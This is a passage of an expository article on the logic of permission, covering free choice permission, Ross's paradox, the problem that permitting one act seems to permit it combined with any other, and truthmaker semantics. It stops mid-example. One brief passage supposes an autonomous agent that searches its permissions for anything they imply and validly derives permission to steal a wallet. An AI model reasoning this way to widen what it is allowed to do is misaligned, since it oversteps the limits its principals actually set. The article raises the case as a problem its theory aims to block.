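# Truthmaker and other hyperintensional semantics of permission: stopping a permission from implying more than was meant

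## What a permission is and how logic can stretch it

Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition, and what follows from claims about them. Scholars in the fourteenth century already knew some of its basic laws, but the modern subject began in earnest with a 1951 article by Georg Henrik von Wright. In the usual deontic logics, permitting one thing can imply permission for another that nobody meant to allow. Truthmaker semantics tries to prevent this by tying a permission to the particular acts that carry out what it says. Kit Fine and, separately, Albert Anglberger, Federico Faroldi and Johannes Korbmacher have applied it to permission since the 2010s.

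A traffic warden who says "You may park here for an hour" may be granting permission, while a passer-by who says it is reporting a permission that already exists. Such reports are the usual subject of the logic of permission, and they are true or false depending on what some code or authority allows. The permissions they report concern conduct. As Sven Ove Hansson points out in his chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, it would be strange to announce that rain is permitted on one's premises but snow is not.

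When people say that someone may do something, they usually mean that the person may also choose not to. Logicians mostly drop that second part, so whatever is obligatory also counts as permitted. This can sound odd, as in saying that a convict "may" spend the next ten years in prison. The distinction between weak and strict permission matters more for what follows. If no rule forbids diving in the harbour, diving there is weakly permitted. If the owner of a private road tells a walker that she may use it, the permission is strict, because the owner has singled out that act as allowed. Most of the literature calls strict permission "strong", but Hansson warns that writers also use "strong permission" for free choice permission, which is described below.

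### Permission in possible worlds

OA means "it is obligatory that A" and PA means "it is permitted that A", where A is a sentence describing something a person does. PA can be defined as "not O(not-A)", because an act is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it. Likewise, OA can be defined as "not P(not-A)", because an act is obligatory when there is no permission to omit it.

Standard deontic logic adds three principles about O to ordinary propositional logic. If it is obligatory that A leads to B, and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory. A and its negation are never both obligatory. Finally, every theorem of the logic is obligatory. Few people find this last principle plausible in itself, but it makes the system easy to work with.

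The meaning of the operators comes from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the usual account. For any given world, some worlds are acceptable, or ideal: everything obligatory in the given world actually happens in them. There is always at least one ideal world. Then:

- OA is true when A holds in every ideal world.
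- PA is true when A holds in at least one ideal world.

Suppose Ann has promised to post a letter, and there are just two ideal worlds. She posts the letter in both, and in one she also buys a newspaper. Posting the letter is then obligatory, and buying a newspaper is permitted. Burning the letter is forbidden because she burns it in neither world.

This P expresses weak permission, since PA means only that there is no obligation not to do A. In standard deontic logic every act is obligatory, forbidden or optional, so an act that a code has not addressed, such as a website's storing of search data before any law mentioned the practice, has no category of its own and counts as permitted.

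### Ross's letter

Under the two truth conditions, if A implies B, then OA implies OB and PA implies PB. This rule is called closure under consequence. It holds because every world where A holds is also a world where B holds. So if all the ideal worlds are A-worlds, they are all B-worlds, and if one of them is an A-world, it is also a B-world. The rule has troubled people since 1941, when Alf Ross published an example about a letter.

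A sentence of the form "A or B" is true whenever A is, so "Ann posts the letter" implies "Ann posts the letter or burns it". By closure, Ann's obligation to post the letter gives her an obligation to post it or burn it. If she burns it, she can say that she has met one of her obligations. Likewise, if Ann may post the letter, it follows that she may post it or burn it. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi 2024) gives a similar example, in which a child's permission to eat an apple implies permission to eat an apple or drink alcohol.

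Doubts about closure are much older than Ross. Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara, in their historical chapter of the same *Handbook*, report an example from Stephen Langton, who died in 1228. A man can visit his sick father only if his father is sick, but a man who wants to visit his sick father does not want his father to be sick. The example also works with "ought" in place of "wants".

Some logicians still defend the rule. In the standard semantics, "Ann may post the letter or burn it" means only that in some ideal world she does one or the other, so it is true if she may post it. Saying this when one could have said "Ann may post it" is unhelpful, but the sentence is still true. This defence is fair as long as nobody takes the sentence to mean that Ann may choose between the two.

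### The free choice principle

People hear permission to do A or B as permission to choose between them. In *An Exact Truthmaker Semantics for Permission and Obligation*, Anglberger, Faroldi and Korbmacher (2016) imagine a host who tells Albert that he may have tiramisu or zabaglione for dessert. Albert concludes that he may have tiramisu, that he may have zabaglione, and that the choice is his. The free choice principle turns this into a rule: P(A or B) implies both PA and PB.

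*Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice* (Fusco 2015) opens with a case that shows how firmly ordinary speech supports the free choice inference. Someone offers you gin or whiskey, but as you reach for the whiskey, he cries out that you can't have it. He seems to have contradicted himself. The offer does not extend to having both drinks, however, and the free choice principle rightly does not imply that it does.

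Standard deontic logic lacks the principle. Suppose there is one ideal world, in which Albert eats tiramisu and no zabaglione. "Albert may have tiramisu or zabaglione" is then true, because he has one of the two in an ideal world, while "Albert may have zabaglione" is false. English allows this reading. Hansson once told a neighbour that he could borrow either the big or the small crowbar, and notes that if the tools had belonged to someone else he might have added "but I do not know which". Without such an addition, the sentence is naturally read as offering a choice. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the choice is part of the sentence's meaning or hearers infer it from the fact that somebody bothered to say the sentence. In either case, a person who wants to act on a permission needs to know which options it allows, and the standard truth condition does not settle that.

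### From one permission to every permission

Adding the free choice principle to standard deontic logic leads to unacceptable conclusions, which can be derived in five lines. *Free choice and homogeneity* (Goldstein 2019) credits Hans Kamp with discovering this conflict in the 1970s.

1. PA. (Assumption: Ann may post the letter.)
2. A implies (A or B). (Propositional logic.)
3. P(A or B). (From 1 and 2, by closure under consequence.)
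4. PA and PB. (From 3, by the free choice principle.)
5. PB. (From 4.)

B can be any act, such as burning the letter or burning down the post office. A and B can also be swapped, so any two permissions imply each other, and a code that permits anything permits everything. A single obligation would also be enough to permit every act. In an argument of von Wright's that Hansson records, Ann's obligation to post the letter implies, by closure, an obligation to post it or do B. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so she may post it or do B, and by free choice she may do B.

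The obvious principle to reject is closure under consequence. Line 3 is the permission version of Ross's letter example, which many people found objectionable before free choice came into the discussion. Rejecting closure blocks the argument, but it does not make the free choice principle safe.

### From asking the way to stealing a wallet

A much weaker rule, replacement of equivalents, also causes trouble. It says that if A and B are logically equivalent, then PA and PB have the same truth value. Closure entails replacement, because equivalent sentences imply each other, but one can accept replacement and reject closure. Ross's inference then fails, because "post" and "post or burn" are not equivalent, but the following derivation, which Hansson takes from Hilpinen, is still valid.

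1. PA. (Assumption: you may ask a stranger the way to the station.)
2. A is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and not-B)". (Propositional logic.)
3. P((A and B) or (A and not-B)). (From 1 and 2, by replacement of equivalents.)
4. P(A and B), and P(A and not-B). (From 3, by the free choice principle.)
5. P(A and B). (From 4.)

Line 2 is harmless, since if you ask the way, you either also do B or you don't. But if B is stealing the stranger's wallet while he answers, then by line 5, permission to ask him the way is also permission to ask him the way and steal his wallet. This is the unwanted conjunction, in which permission to do A becomes permission to do A together with any B.

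This seems less damaging than the previous result because B is permitted only together with A, but in one case even that limit disappears. Anglberger and colleagues observe that we might want someone to have permission to go home or not go home without having permission to kill the cat or not kill the cat. Both "or" sentences are true whatever happens, so they are logically equivalent. Replacement therefore turns the first permission into the second, and free choice then yields permission to kill the cat, or to do anything else we substitute for it.

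Obligation has the same problem if it is still definable as the lack of a permission to omit. By free choice, permission to omit A or omit B implies permission to omit A. So if Ann has no permission to omit A, she has no permission to omit A or omit B. Omitting at least one of the two is equivalent to not doing both, so an obligation to do A implies an obligation to do both A and B. For example, if Ann has a duty to post a letter, it follows that she has a duty to post it and rob the post office.

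Hansson thinks the wallet derivation has had less attention than it deserves, and takes it as a sign that the free choice principle itself may be at fault. Anglberger and colleagues keep that principle and give up replacement instead. The derivation proves only that the two rules together yield the unwanted conjunction, so choosing which rule to drop requires further reasons.

### Refusing the swap

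An operator is hyperintensional when replacing a sentence inside it with a logically or necessarily equivalent one can make a true statement false. Treating P as hyperintensional means rejecting the step from line 1 to line 3 in the wallet derivation. On this view, "you may ask the way" can be true while "you may ask the way and steal the wallet, or ask the way and not steal it" is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same pair of logical forms to explain the term.

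The refusal has some intuitive appeal. The two sentences inside the permissions hold in exactly the same worlds, but the longer one lists theft among the ways of doing what it describes. Someone who tells you that you may ask for directions has not listed theft as a way of doing so. In truthmaker semantics, the two sentences therefore differ in which acts exactly carry them out.

It is also a larger step than it may look, because in a possible-worlds semantics the content of a sentence is the set of worlds where it is true. Equivalent sentences have the same set, so no operator on such sets can distinguish between them. Neighbourhood semantics abandons ideal worlds and simply lists, for each world, the sets of worlds that have a given status there. It is flexible enough to do without closure, but it still allows replacement of equivalents. Someone who wants free choice without the unwanted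 conjunction therefore can't get it by adjusting which worlds count as ideal. Fine, in *Permission and possible worlds* (2014), argues more generally that if statements of permission are to guide action, no account of their truth in terms of possible worlds can be correct.

Intensionalists in metaphysics hold that two facts are the same if they obtain in the same possible worlds, a disputed view that Fine and Williamson (2026) discuss in a public debate. Hyperintensional theories of permission need finer distinctions, at least between the contents of sentences. Faroldi's *Deontic Modals are Hyperintensional* (2019) defends such distinctions for deontic words in general, partly by arguing that they resolve both Ross's paradox and the free choice puzzle.

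Hansson describes replacement of equivalents as an immensely simplifying assumption that deontic logicians make almost universally, and says that it is hard to build an interesting deontic logic without it. Forbidding every replacement would also go too far, since anyone who may sing and dance may surely dance and sing. A hyperintensional theory therefore needs to explain why this replacement is acceptable and the one in the wallet derivation is not.

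These bad derivations do little harm among people, because nobody who is permitted to ask for directions looks for a proof that he may steal. Shi mentions the hope that autonomous agents could use deontic logic to reason about what they may do. An agent that searches for anything its permissions can be made to imply would derive permission to steal a wallet as easily as permission to ask the way to the station, and its proof would be valid in that logic.

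The task is therefore to write a permission that implies only what was intended. Blocking every inference would not work, because Albert must still be able to infer that he may have the tiramisu.

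## Deciding which inferences to keep and which to block

Anyone who designs a logic of permission has to decide what "you may" should imply. Most of the discussion is about six inferences. The second column of the table shows whether each is valid in standard deontic logic, which defines permission in terms of ideal worlds.

| Inference | Ideal worlds | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice: from P(A or B) to PA and PB | Fails | An offer of gin or whiskey leaves the choice to the guest | A speaker can add "but I don't know which" |
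| Converse of free choice: from PA and PB to P(A or B) | Holds | A guest who may have either drink gains nothing new from "gin or whiskey" | "A or B" may also cover doing both |
| Unwanted conjunction: from PA to P(A and B) | Fails | An unconditional permission seems to stand whatever else one does | Asking the way would cover asking the way and stealing a wallet |
| Ross's inference for permission: from PA to P(A or B) | Holds | "A or B" is true whenever A is | Hearers take the conclusion as an offer of B |
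| Part from whole: from P(A and B) to PA | Holds | Nobody can do A and B without doing A | A may be acceptable only together with B |
| Both from each: from PA and PB to P(A and B) | Fails | Permissions for unrelated acts usually combine | A guest who may have either drink may not be entitled to two |

Permission for a whole often does not extend to its parts. A farm stall may let customers take a box of eggs and leave three pounds, but this does not permit them just to take the eggs. Besides Langton's example of the sick father, the historical chapter in the *Handbook* edited by Gabbay and colleagues records a twelfth-century counterexample from Peter of Poitiers to the closure rule behind this inference. A sinner who wants to repent of a sin does not therefore want to be guilty of it, although nobody can repent without being guilty. Later philosophers concluded that the corresponding rule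 for permission also needs restrictions.

Permission to do each of two things is not always permission to do both. Barker (2010), in *Free choice permission as resource-sensitive reasoning*, treats permission as a limited resource, so someone who may eat an apple or a pear can use the permission on either fruit but not on both. Fusco restates free choice to allow for this limit. In her version, if you may have gin or whiskey, then you may have the whiskey if you do not take the gin, and vice versa. This leaves open whether you may have both.

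*Open Reading without Free Choice* (Anglberger, Dong and Roy, 2014) points out that von Wright eventually built both free choice and its converse into one definition. The seemingly harmless converse is the inference from "you may drink gin" and "you may drink whiskey" to "you may drink gin or whiskey". It fails if drinking both counts as a way of drinking gin or whiskey, because the two separate permissions do not cover drinking both.

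These cases favour keeping free choice and blocking the last four inferences as general rules. Particular permissions may still combine or divide, but that has to come from the code, not from logic.

### Why dropping closure is not enough

Ross's inference and the inference from whole to part both depend on closure under consequence. In neighbourhood semantics, PA is true when the set of A-worlds is on a list of permitted sets. That list need not be closed under consequence, so both inferences fail.

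Adding free choice means that whenever the union of two sets is on the list, both sets are on it too. If X is on the list and Z is a subset of X, then X is the union of Z and X, so Z must also be on the list. Every subset of a permitted set is therefore permitted.

The worlds where you ask the way and steal a wallet are a subset of those where you ask the way, so permission to ask the way again implies permission to do both. The empty set is also a subset, so permission to ask the way implies permission to ask the way and not ask it. If someone may go home or not go home, the list of permitted sets must include the set of all worlds. It then includes every set, so everything is permitted. Adding conditions to the list can't prevent these results, because they follow from free choice and from using sets of worlds as contents.

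### Restricting free choice

In *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, Governatori and Rotolo (2019) keep replacement of equivalents and weaken free choice instead. They give two reasons for keeping replacement. First, it holds in every neighbourhood model, so a logic without it needs a different kind of semantics. Second, without it some plain conflicts stop being contradictions. For example, an obligation to do A or B would no longer logically contradict an obligation to do neither.

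They also think that free choice is wrong as it stands. In their example, etiquette at a dinner party allows guests to eat or to speak but forbids speaking while eating. By free choice, each guest has permission to eat and permission to speak. Once a guest starts eating, speaking is therefore both permitted and forbidden.

This counterexample seems weak to me, because etiquette here forbids a combination of acts, and permission to do each of two acts need not include permission to do both.

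The contradiction appears because Governatori and Rotolo write the rule as a ban on speaking that takes effect when a guest eats. With Fusco's conditional version there is no conflict, because a guest who is not eating may speak.

Their other example shows why some form of free choice is still needed. An online shop lets customers whose clothes do not fit either exchange the item or keep it and take a refund of 10, but not both. Customers who are entitled to an exchange and choose it must send back the original packaging. Without any free choice principle, we cannot derive that a customer may exchange the item, or therefore that the customer must return the packaging.

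Governatori and Rotolo therefore propose a guarded principle for strict permission:

- If A or B is strictly permitted and A is forbidden, then B is strictly permitted.
- If A or B is strictly permitted and neither A nor B is forbidden, then each is strictly permitted.

Strict permission must mean more than the absence of a prohibition here, because otherwise the second clause would be trivial. The paper develops six systems, which differ in how many of the options must pass the check, whether the check includes what other obligations imply, and whether closure holds.

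The guard blocks permission to steal only if there is a suitable prohibition. By replacement, permission to ask the way is still permission either to ask and steal or to ask and not steal. If neither combination is forbidden, both become strictly permitted, so a combination can be strictly permitted just because no rule covers it. In the four systems without closure, even a ban on stealing may not be enough, because it does not imply a ban on asking the way and stealing.

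Governatori and Rotolo acknowledge another unwanted inference, which they call a "controlled" explosion. If someone has strict permission to do A or not do A, then every act that is merely not forbidden becomes strictly permitted. They suggest an axiom that rules out strict permission for tautologies. The axiom doesn't help in the two systems with closure, because any strict permission there implies permission for every tautology.

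### Permitting every way of acting

One can also accept the unwanted conjunction. On the "open reading" of permission, you may do A if and only if every way of doing A is acceptable. Anglberger, Dong and Roy count PA as true when every individual act that is an instance of A is normatively OK. The idea goes back to von Wright, who described permission as freedom to choose between all the alternatives that the permitted thing covers (quoted in Dong 2017, *Permission in Non-Monotonic Normative Reasoning*).

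Free choice follows because any instance of drinking gin is also an instance of drinking gin or whiskey. So if every instance of drinking gin or whiskey is OK, every instance of drinking gin is OK, and the same goes for whiskey. With "or" and "and" understood in the usual way, the open reading reverses the ideal-worlds result for every inference in the table except the converse of free choice. Ross's inference and the inference from whole to part now fail, as they should, but the unwanted conjunction and the inference from each to both hold.

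Anglberger, Dong and Roy discuss the obvious objection. Suppose you may smoke outside a building. You could smoke there while robbing the other smokers, and that is still an instance of smoking, so on the open reading it would have to be OK. They offer three replies:

- What was really permitted was smoking and not robbing anyone.
- The open reading is a default, and exceptional cases call for a revision of the permissions.
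- "Every instance" means every instance that is not illegal for some other reason.

Under the first reply, a permission to smoke needs an exception for every crime that someone could commit while smoking. The second postpones the problem until somebody notices a bad case. The third is more practical, but it has the same weakness as the guarded principle, because smoking while doing something harmful that no rule yet forbids would count as a permitted way of smoking.

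They still have a good argument for the open reading. A judge who knows only what is forbidden can establish that an act is not illegal, but some legal systems do not treat everything that is not forbidden as allowed. Under the open reading, the judge can also check whether the act is an instance of something permitted.

Anglberger, Dong and Roy also show that one can hold the open reading without free choice, by denying that every instance of A is an instance of "A or B". For example, a cook who can only make baked oysters is not offering a choice of oysters or pizza. This approach gives up free choice, the inference most worth keeping, yet permission to smoke still implies permission to smoke while robbing someone, since that is still smoking. In *Open Reading and Free Choice Permission*, Roy, Dong and Gratzl (2019) look for a better balance by combining non-monotonic reasoning, in which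 new information can defeat a conclusion, with logics that limit how premises may be reused or discarded.

### Free choice as meaning or as implicature

Free choice may not belong in the logic, because it may be a conversational implicature, something that hearers infer from a speaker's choice of words beyond what the sentence means. For example, "Some guests left" usually suggests that some stayed, although it would still be true if they had all left. Fusco reports that analyses following Kratzer and Shimoyama (2002), notably Fox's (2007), treat free choice as an unusual implicature of this kind.

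When a host says that Albert may have tiramisu or zabaglione, he reasons roughly as follows. If she had said just "tiramisu", she would have suggested that zabaglione was not available, and vice versa. She avoided both suggestions, so it can't be that only one dessert is allowed. At least one is allowed, so both are. On this account, standard deontic logic gives the right meaning for the sentence, and the listener infers the choice through ordinary conversational reasoning.

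The best evidence for the pragmatic view comes from negation. "You can't have soup or salad" means that you can have neither. If "you can have soup or salad" meant that each is allowed, its negation would be true even if only one were forbidden. Implicatures typically disappear under negation, and free choice seems to do the same.

Evidence from cancellation is mixed. A speaker can take back an ordinary implicature, as in "some guests left, in fact all of them did", but cannot offer gin or whiskey and then refuse the whiskey without seeming to contradict himself. Yet free choice disappears if he adds "but I don't know which" or "but I won't tell you which" (the latter discussed in William Starr's SALT 26 slides). Goldstein shows that a semantic theory can allow for this by giving such sentences a different underlying structure, in which the two options merge into one. Experiments give the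 semantic side some support. Chemla and Bott (2014) studied how adults process these sentences, Tieu and colleagues (2016) studied how children acquire them, and both found marked differences between free choice and standard implicatures.

Fox's explanation also requires the hearer to conclude that doing both is not permitted. That fits the gin and whiskey example, but not one where a host would happily serve two desserts. According to Fusco, Fox has reservations about this part of his account.

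The case for semantic free choice is stronger when the aim is to design a permission operator than when it is to describe English. Fine wants permissions to guide action, and an implicature cannot always do that, because it depends on a speaker having chosen one sentence over another. When a permission is derived in the middle of a proof, nobody has chosen the words, so a hearer has no such choice to reason from. One can therefore accept the pragmatic account of ordinary speech and still want an operator that has free choice as part of its meaning.

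Shubert (2019) translates "may P or Q", in situations of choice, directly as "may P and may Q". This gives the right result for explicit offers but doesn't help with a permission such as "you may take a dessert", which has several options but no "or" to translate.

### Goldstein's impossibility results

Goldstein sets out three results showing that building free choice into the meaning of permission has unwelcome consequences. One, due to Kamp, uses closure to derive every permission from any other. The other two rely instead on double prohibition, the principle that if you may not do A or B, then you may not do A and you may not do B.

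For the first of these, Goldstein assumes free choice, double prohibition and two general principles about implication, transitivity and contraposition. By transitivity, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. By contraposition, if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A.

1. P(A or B) implies PB. (Free choice.)
2. Not-PB implies not-P(A or B). (From 1, by contraposition.)
3. Not-P(A or B) implies not-PA. (Double prohibition.)
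4. Not-PB implies not-PA. (From 2 and 3, by transitivity.)
5. PA implies PB. (From 4, by contraposition.)

Once again, any permission implies any other. Contraposing line 3 gives "PA implies P(A or B)", which is Ross's inference for permission. Someone who rejects that inference but wants to keep double prohibition must therefore limit contraposition.

Limiting contraposition does not block the result that, for any two acts, either both are permitted or neither is. Goldstein calls this the "Interconnectedness of All Things". The proof uses only free choice, double prohibition, transitivity, the law of excluded middle (every sentence or its negation holds) and reasoning by cases. Either you may do A or B, or you may not. If you may, then by free choice you may do each. If you may not, then by double prohibition you may do neither.

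Theorists have given up different premises. Barker keeps free choice and explains double prohibition pragmatically. Starr and Willer keep both principles and drop contraposition, while Aher and Aloni give up some instances of excluded middle. In Goldstein's theory, "Mary may have soup or salad" is true if she may have each, false if she may have neither, and undefined if she may have only one. Goldstein counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is true whenever the premises are true and the conclusion is defined.

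All the principles above then still hold except transitivity. Permission to have soup implies permission to have soup or salad, because the conclusion is defined only when the two dishes have the same status. Permission to have soup or salad implies permission to have salad, but permission to have soup does not imply permission to have salad. This preserves much ordinary reasoning, but someone who works out permissions over several steps can reach a false conclusion even when each step is valid.

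### Fine's argument against possible worlds

Giving up replacement of equivalents avoids the unwanted conjunction without a guard or a list of exceptions. A defender of possible worlds may answer that the wallet derivation depends on an odd sentence containing "or", and that "or" causes the problem rather than replacement. Fine argues in *Permission and possible worlds* that no possible-worlds account of permission can make permission a guide to action, and he intends this argument to apply more widely.

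An example without "or" shows how such an argument can work. In *World Domination in Decision Theory and Formal Epistemology* (2021), Stephen Yablo adapts one of Fine's cases to a problem about rational choice. A garden contains infinitely many apples, all but one of them safe. "Almost all" means all but a finite number. The case applies to permission as follows.

1. Eve may eat almost all the safe apples. (Assumption.)
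2. She eats almost all the safe apples in exactly the worlds where she eats almost all the apples. (One apple cannot make the difference between leaving finitely many and leaving infinitely many.)
3. Eve may eat almost all the apples. (From 1 and 2, if permission depends only on sets of worlds.)
4. If Eve may do something, she may do it in any way she chooses. (Permission as a guide to action.)
5. Eating every apple, including the bad one, is a way of eating almost all the apples.
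6. Eve may eat every apple, including the bad one. (From 3, 4 and 5.)

A defender of possible-worlds semantics can reject line 4 and hold that a permission guarantees only that some way of acting on it is acceptable. Eve would then know that she can safely eat almost all the apples, but not which ones to avoid. This account of "may" is coherent, but it gives up the idea that she can act on the permission without further advice.

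Yablo denies that eating every apple is a way of eating almost all the safe ones. If it were, the original permission would already have been too generous, and replacement would have done no harm. When Eve eats every apple, she does eat almost all the safe ones, but the bad apple contributes nothing to that. It does contribute to her eating almost all the apples, since it is one of them. So although the two sentences are true in the same worlds, different acts carry them out.

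The argument therefore works only if we have a principled way to tell which parts of an act help to carry out an instruction. Without replacement, something else must also explain why an obligation to do A or B conflicts with an obligation to do neither, which was Governatori and Rotolo's worry. In *Compliance and Command II, Imperatives and Deontics*, Fine (2018) approaches permission and obligation through imperatives, using a semantics that starts from the acts that comply with a command.

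## Describing acts and what exactly carries out an instruction

Whether eating every apple is a way of eating almost all the safe ones depends on which parts of the act help to carry out the instruction. A possible world doesn't distinguish those parts, because it includes everything that happens, relevant or not. Truthmaker semantics starts from acts, which can be as small as dropping a letter into a box. It needs an account of how small acts make up larger ones and rules for assigning acts to sentences.

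### Acts and their parts

An act space is a set of acts together with a relation of part to whole. For example, asking the way is part of the act of asking the way and thanking the stranger. Every act is part of itself, a part of a part is a part, and two different acts can't each be part of the other. Any two acts x and y have a fusion, x + y, which is the smallest act that contains both, meaning that any act with x and y as parts also has x + y as a part.

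The order of x and y makes no difference to their fusion, and neither does repetition, since x + x is x. If a rule requires people to knock before they enter, the act space has to include knocking before entering as a separate act, because the fusion of a knock and an entrance leaves the order open. Likewise, for a rule about how many biscuits a guest may take, the act space needs a separate act for each biscuit.

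Some of these fusions are impossible to perform, such as posting a letter and burning it unposted. Truthmaker semantics usually keeps them anyway, so that every pair of acts has a fusion. Many versions also include a null act, which is part of every act and amounts to doing nothing in particular. Fusing the null act with any other act just gives that other act. An instruction that the null act exactly carries out requires nothing.

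### Exact compliance and the three connectives

An act exactly complies with an instruction if it carries out the instruction and has no part irrelevant to doing so. Dropping a letter into a box exactly complies with "post the letter", but dropping it in while whistling does not. An act exactly contravenes an instruction if it violates the instruction and has no part irrelevant to the violation. Korbmacher (2022), in *Proof Systems for Exact Entailment*, illustrates the same idea for descriptions. A ball's being red exactly makes it true that the ball is coloured, but its being red and round does not, because its shape is irrelevant to whether it is coloured.

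Many acts, such as whistling, neither comply with the instruction "post the letter" nor contravene it. In every possible world, by contrast, Ann either posts the letter or doesn't. Aloni, Baltag and colleagues (2026) note in *Teams, Truthmakers, Translations* that the basic framework also lets a single state make the same sentence both true and false, unless a theorist adds a condition to rule this out.

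Whoever applies the theory has to supply two lists for each of the simplest instructions, one of the acts that exactly comply with it and one of the acts that exactly contravene it. This assumes that one can separate the relevant parts of an act from the rest, which critics deny for some acts.

Given these lists, three clauses settle every instruction built with "not", "and" and "or". They go back to Bas van Fraassen, who in 1969 used a theory of facts to analyse a kind of implication called tautological entailment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Facts* records. Fine applies them to imperatives in this form:

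- **Not.** An act exactly complies with "not A" if it exactly contravenes A, and it exactly contravenes "not A" if it exactly complies with A. Leaving a wallet alone complies with "do not steal the wallet" because it contravenes "steal the wallet".
- **And.** An act exactly complies with "A and B" if it is the fusion of an act that complies with A and an act that complies with B. It exactly contravenes "A and B" if it contravenes either one. Someone told to lock the door and close the window complies by doing both, and contravenes by leaving the door unlocked.
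- **Or.** An act exactly complies with "A or B" if it complies with either one. It exactly contravenes "A or B" if it is the fusion of an act that contravenes A and an act that contravenes B. Drinking gin complies with "drink gin or whiskey", and contravening it takes refusing both.

Under these clauses, "not (A or B)" and "not A and not B" have the same content, because the fusions that contravene "A or B" are the ones that carry out "not A and not B". This partly restores the conflict that Governatori and Rotolo feared losing, between an obligation to do A or B and an obligation to do neither. The two obligations now concern an instruction and its negation, so a theory of obligation only has to rule out requiring both.

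### The wallet case in full

Let A be "ask the stranger the way" and B be "steal his wallet". The act space has four atomic acts:

- s: asking the way aloud
- m: asking the way by pointing at a map
- w: taking the wallet
- l: leaving the wallet alone

Both s and m exactly comply with A, w exactly complies with B, and l exactly contravenes B. The four acts and their fusions, together with the null act, make sixteen acts in all. The clauses then give these contents:

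| Instruction | Acts that exactly comply |
|---|---|
| A | s, m |
| not B | l |
| A or B | s, m, w |
| A and B | s + w, m + w |
| A and not B | s + l, m + l |
| (A and B) or (A and not B) | s + w, m + w, s + l, m + l |
| A and A | s, m, s + m |
| A or (A and B) | s, m, s + w, m + w |

The wallet derivation replaced A with the classically equivalent "(A and B) or (A and not B)", but the contents of the two formulas share no acts. Every act in the content of the longer formula includes doing something about the wallet, and no act in the content of A does.

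"A or (A and B)" is also classically equivalent to A, and it shows that an act can exactly comply with an instruction while doing more than the minimum. The act s + w exactly complies with it, although s alone would have been enough, because the theft is part of one of the options in the instruction. This suits permissions, since "you may ask the way, or ask the way and steal his wallet" permits more than "you may ask the way".

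More surprisingly, "A and A" can differ in content from A. You comply with "A and A" by combining a way of doing A with the same or a different way of doing A. If A is asking, and you can ask aloud or by pointing at a map, then doing both complies with "A and A" but not with A. If there were only one way of asking, the two contents would be the same.

Fine's inclusive version of the semantics avoids this by adding two rules. If two acts exactly comply with a simple instruction, so does their fusion, and any act that complies with "A and B" also complies with "A or B". "A and A" then always has the same content as A. However, drinking both also exactly complies with "drink gin or whiskey", and taking two biscuits exactly complies with "take a biscuit". If a permission allows every act in its content, a guest offered gin or whiskey may have both. The non-inclusive clauses above fit such offers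 better, and the difference between A and "A and A" seems a minor drawback.

### When one command follows from another

In the possible-worlds account, B follows from A if everyone who does A does B. Fine's test for imperatives adds a second requirement. B follows from A when:

- every act that exactly complies with A contains an act that exactly complies with B, and
- every act that exactly complies with B is part of an act that exactly complies with A.

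Ross's inference goes from "post the letter" to "post the letter or burn it". Posting the letter complies with both the premise and the conclusion. Burning the letter also complies with the conclusion, but it is not part of any act that exactly complies with the premise. The conclusion therefore gives Ann an option that the original command did not, so the inference fails.

Under the test, a command to do two things implies the command to do each one. "Post the letter and buy stamps" implies "post the letter", because every act that complies with both contains a posting, and every posting is part of such an act. Similarly, "(A and B) or (A and not B)", from the wallet derivation, implies A because every act in its content includes asking the way. A does not imply the disjunction, because asking the way includes neither taking the wallet nor leaving it alone.

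A less welcome result is that "ask the way" does not imply "ask the way and ask the way" in the wallet case, because the act s + m complies with the conclusion but is not part of s or of m. The inclusive semantics allows this inference.

Under Fine's test, a command to do the whole of something implies a command to do a part of it. The farm stall's permission does not divide in that way, so permissions need a different relation. In *Logic for exact entailment*, Fine and Jago (2018) study a stricter one, in which A exactly entails B if every act that exactly complies with A also exactly complies with B.

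Exact entailment and Fine's test often give opposite results. "Post the letter" exactly entails "post the letter or burn it", but "post the letter and buy stamps" does not exactly entail "post the letter", because buying stamps is irrelevant to posting.

This is useful for free choice. Suppose a permission holds when every act in its content is permitted, leaving aside for now how a code of conduct determines which acts are permitted. Permission to do A or B then gives permission to do A, because A exactly entails "A or B". Permission to ask the way does not give permission to ask the way and steal a wallet, because "ask the way and steal a wallet" does not exactly entail "ask the way".

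With several premises, exact entailment can mean two things. On the distributive reading, an act that exactly complies with each premise separately must also exactly comply with the conclusion. On the collective reading, an act that exactly complies with the conjunction of the premises must do so. Korbmacher shows that the two readings can give different results even when the conclusion is one of the premises. A and B together entail A on the distributive reading but not on the collective reading, where adding a premise can therefore remove a conclusion. He works with the distributive reading because joining the premises with "and" gives the collective one.

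### Which rewordings are safe

A theory that gives up replacement of equivalents still needs a criterion for which rewordings are harmless. In the simplest sense, two instructions are interchangeable if they have the same exact content, so that each exactly entails the other. Which rewordings qualify depends partly on the version of the semantics. Besides the non-inclusive and inclusive versions, Fine has a "replete" one. It keeps the inclusive rules and requires every sentence to have at least one exact truthmaker and at least one exact falsemaker. It also adds convexity, which means that an act complies if it contains one complying act and is part of another.

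| Sentences compared | Non-inclusive | Inclusive | Replete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and A" | Same | Same | Same |
| "A or A", A | Same | Same | Same |
| "not not A", A | Same | Same | Same |
| "not (A or B)", "not A and not B" | Same | Same | Same |
| "A and (B or C)", "(A and B) or (A and C)" | Same | Same | Same |
| "A and A", A | Can differ | Same | Same |
| "A or (B and C)", "(A or B) and (A or C)" | Can differ | Can differ | Same |
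| "A or (A and B)", A | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |
| "(A and B) or (A and not B)", A | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |

"Sing and dance" and "dance and sing" are interchangeable because order does not matter in a fusion. Grouping does not matter either, whether the sentences are joined by "and" or by "or". The swap in the wallet derivation fails in all three versions, so blocking it does not require choosing between them.

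Convexity can still make a permission cover more than was meant. Suppose a café offers staff either a sandwich or a sandwich with crisps and a drink. A sandwich with crisps lies between the two options, so in the replete semantics it exactly complies with the offer, although the café may have meant to exclude it.

In the non-inclusive and inclusive versions, two instructions can have the same content while their negations have different contents. The reason is that "not" replaces the complying acts with the contravening ones, and sameness of content guarantees nothing about those. Compare these two instructions:

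1. Take a coat, and go by bus or by train.
2. Take a coat and go by bus, or take a coat and go by train.

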